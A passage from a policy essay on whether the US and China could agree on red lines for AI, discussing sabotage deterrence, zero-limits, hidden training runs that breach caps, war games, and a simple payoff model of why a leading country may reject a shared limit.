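Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race creates these dangers with or without MAIM. That seems right and is a fair defence of talking about red lines. It is a weaker argument for relying on sabotage, because a government that strikes on bad information does the same damage whether or not it has a doctrine.

### What is left of "none"

"No gas" and "no nuclear weapons" worked as limits because nobody had to decide how much was too much. As far as anyone outside the governments knows, a limit of zero is still possible for machines launching nuclear weapons. It may also be possible for biological weapons made with AI's help, since no case is publicly known. It is no longer possible for attacks without human approval, which naval guns have been able to make for decades, or, if Bessent is right about the Chinese models, for cyberattacks with AI. Companies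 have also already passed the proposed limit of 10^26 operations for training a model.

Fully automated AI research may still be a line that nobody has crossed, but it is an unusual case of "none" as a limit. A ban on poison gas forbids even the first shell, while a ban on full automation would let companies keep automating, as they already are, until only one human researcher was left.

Governments that can't agree on a complete ban could instead agree to go no further than they already have. The armies in Korea did something like this when they made the line of contact their armistice line, but they needed months of talks to accept it, even though they could see where their own troops stood. There is no agreed measure of how far each country has got in AI, and each government would have reasons to misstate its position. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips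 or concentrating them in large data centres. That would be easier to see, but both countries already do these things and would have to agree on how much to stop.

### Could a breach go unmentioned?

The US government knew that Soviet pilots were fighting over Korea and kept quiet, and the limit on open war survived. It could also keep quiet if its spies found a Chinese training run above an agreed cap. Silence would leave the cap in place for everyone else, whereas publishing the discovery could expose the spies and would bring demands for retaliation.

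But the Soviet pilots did limited harm. They fought in one area, they did not bomb the UN army, and American pilots could see from day to day how many there were. A hidden training run might be twice the cap or 20 times. Its effect would also last longer than the pilots' did, because the model would remain after the conflict ended. A government could tolerate a rival's hidden run only if it were confident that the run would not give the rival a lead too large to close, and it would rarely know that from outside.

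Governments may find it easier to tolerate small acts of sabotage. In the war games on AI that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both kept developing AI more slowly, and the situation stayed stable. This is closer to what happened over the Yalu, where the two sides fought steadily in secret and neither government had to respond in public. The games are only weak evidence, because there were few of them and the players were not real leaders. Such a stand-off would also limit the fighting without limiting AI, which neither team managed to halt.

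Secrets would also be harder to keep now. In 1951 two governments controlled nearly everyone who knew about the pilots. With AI, private companies, their employees and outside researchers all see parts of what happens, and the companies disclosed the agent incidents themselves.

### The trouble with being ahead

The more confident the leading country is that it will win a race, the more it gives up by accepting a shared limit. Suppose that two countries each gain 100 by winning a race for superintelligence and lose 100 if the other wins, and that an agreed limit leaves both at zero. The race could also end in a disaster in which each loses 1,000. If the leader thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 40 to it before it counts the risk of disaster, so it will accept the limit only if it puts that risk above about 4 percent. If it thinks it has a 90 percent chance, the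 risk has to be above about 7 percent. The country that is behind prefers the limit even if it thinks there is no risk of disaster.

The two governments can agree on where the line is and still disagree about whether to keep it, because one of them doubts the danger. The country that is behind also has to worry that the leader will abandon the limit as soon as its lead looks secure. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

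How far ahead the United States is depends on what one measures. Bessent put China many years behind in chips, but Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney think the two countries' AI abilities are probably only months apart. If the second estimate better predicts who would win, neither government should be confident of winning, and in the example above a country with an even chance prefers the limit whatever the risk of disaster. Uncertainty would then help a limit if both leaders admitted it. It may not help much in practice, since players in the skyscraper experiments often failed to match over a difference of a dollar.

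A lead in AI makes a country more tempted to break some limits than others. Having more chips makes it tempting to train a larger model, but gives a president no new reason to let a computer launch the missiles. The temptation is strongest for limits that slow down an army. A general who expects his better targeting system to beat an enemy that waits for an officer's approval will want to know why he has to wait too.
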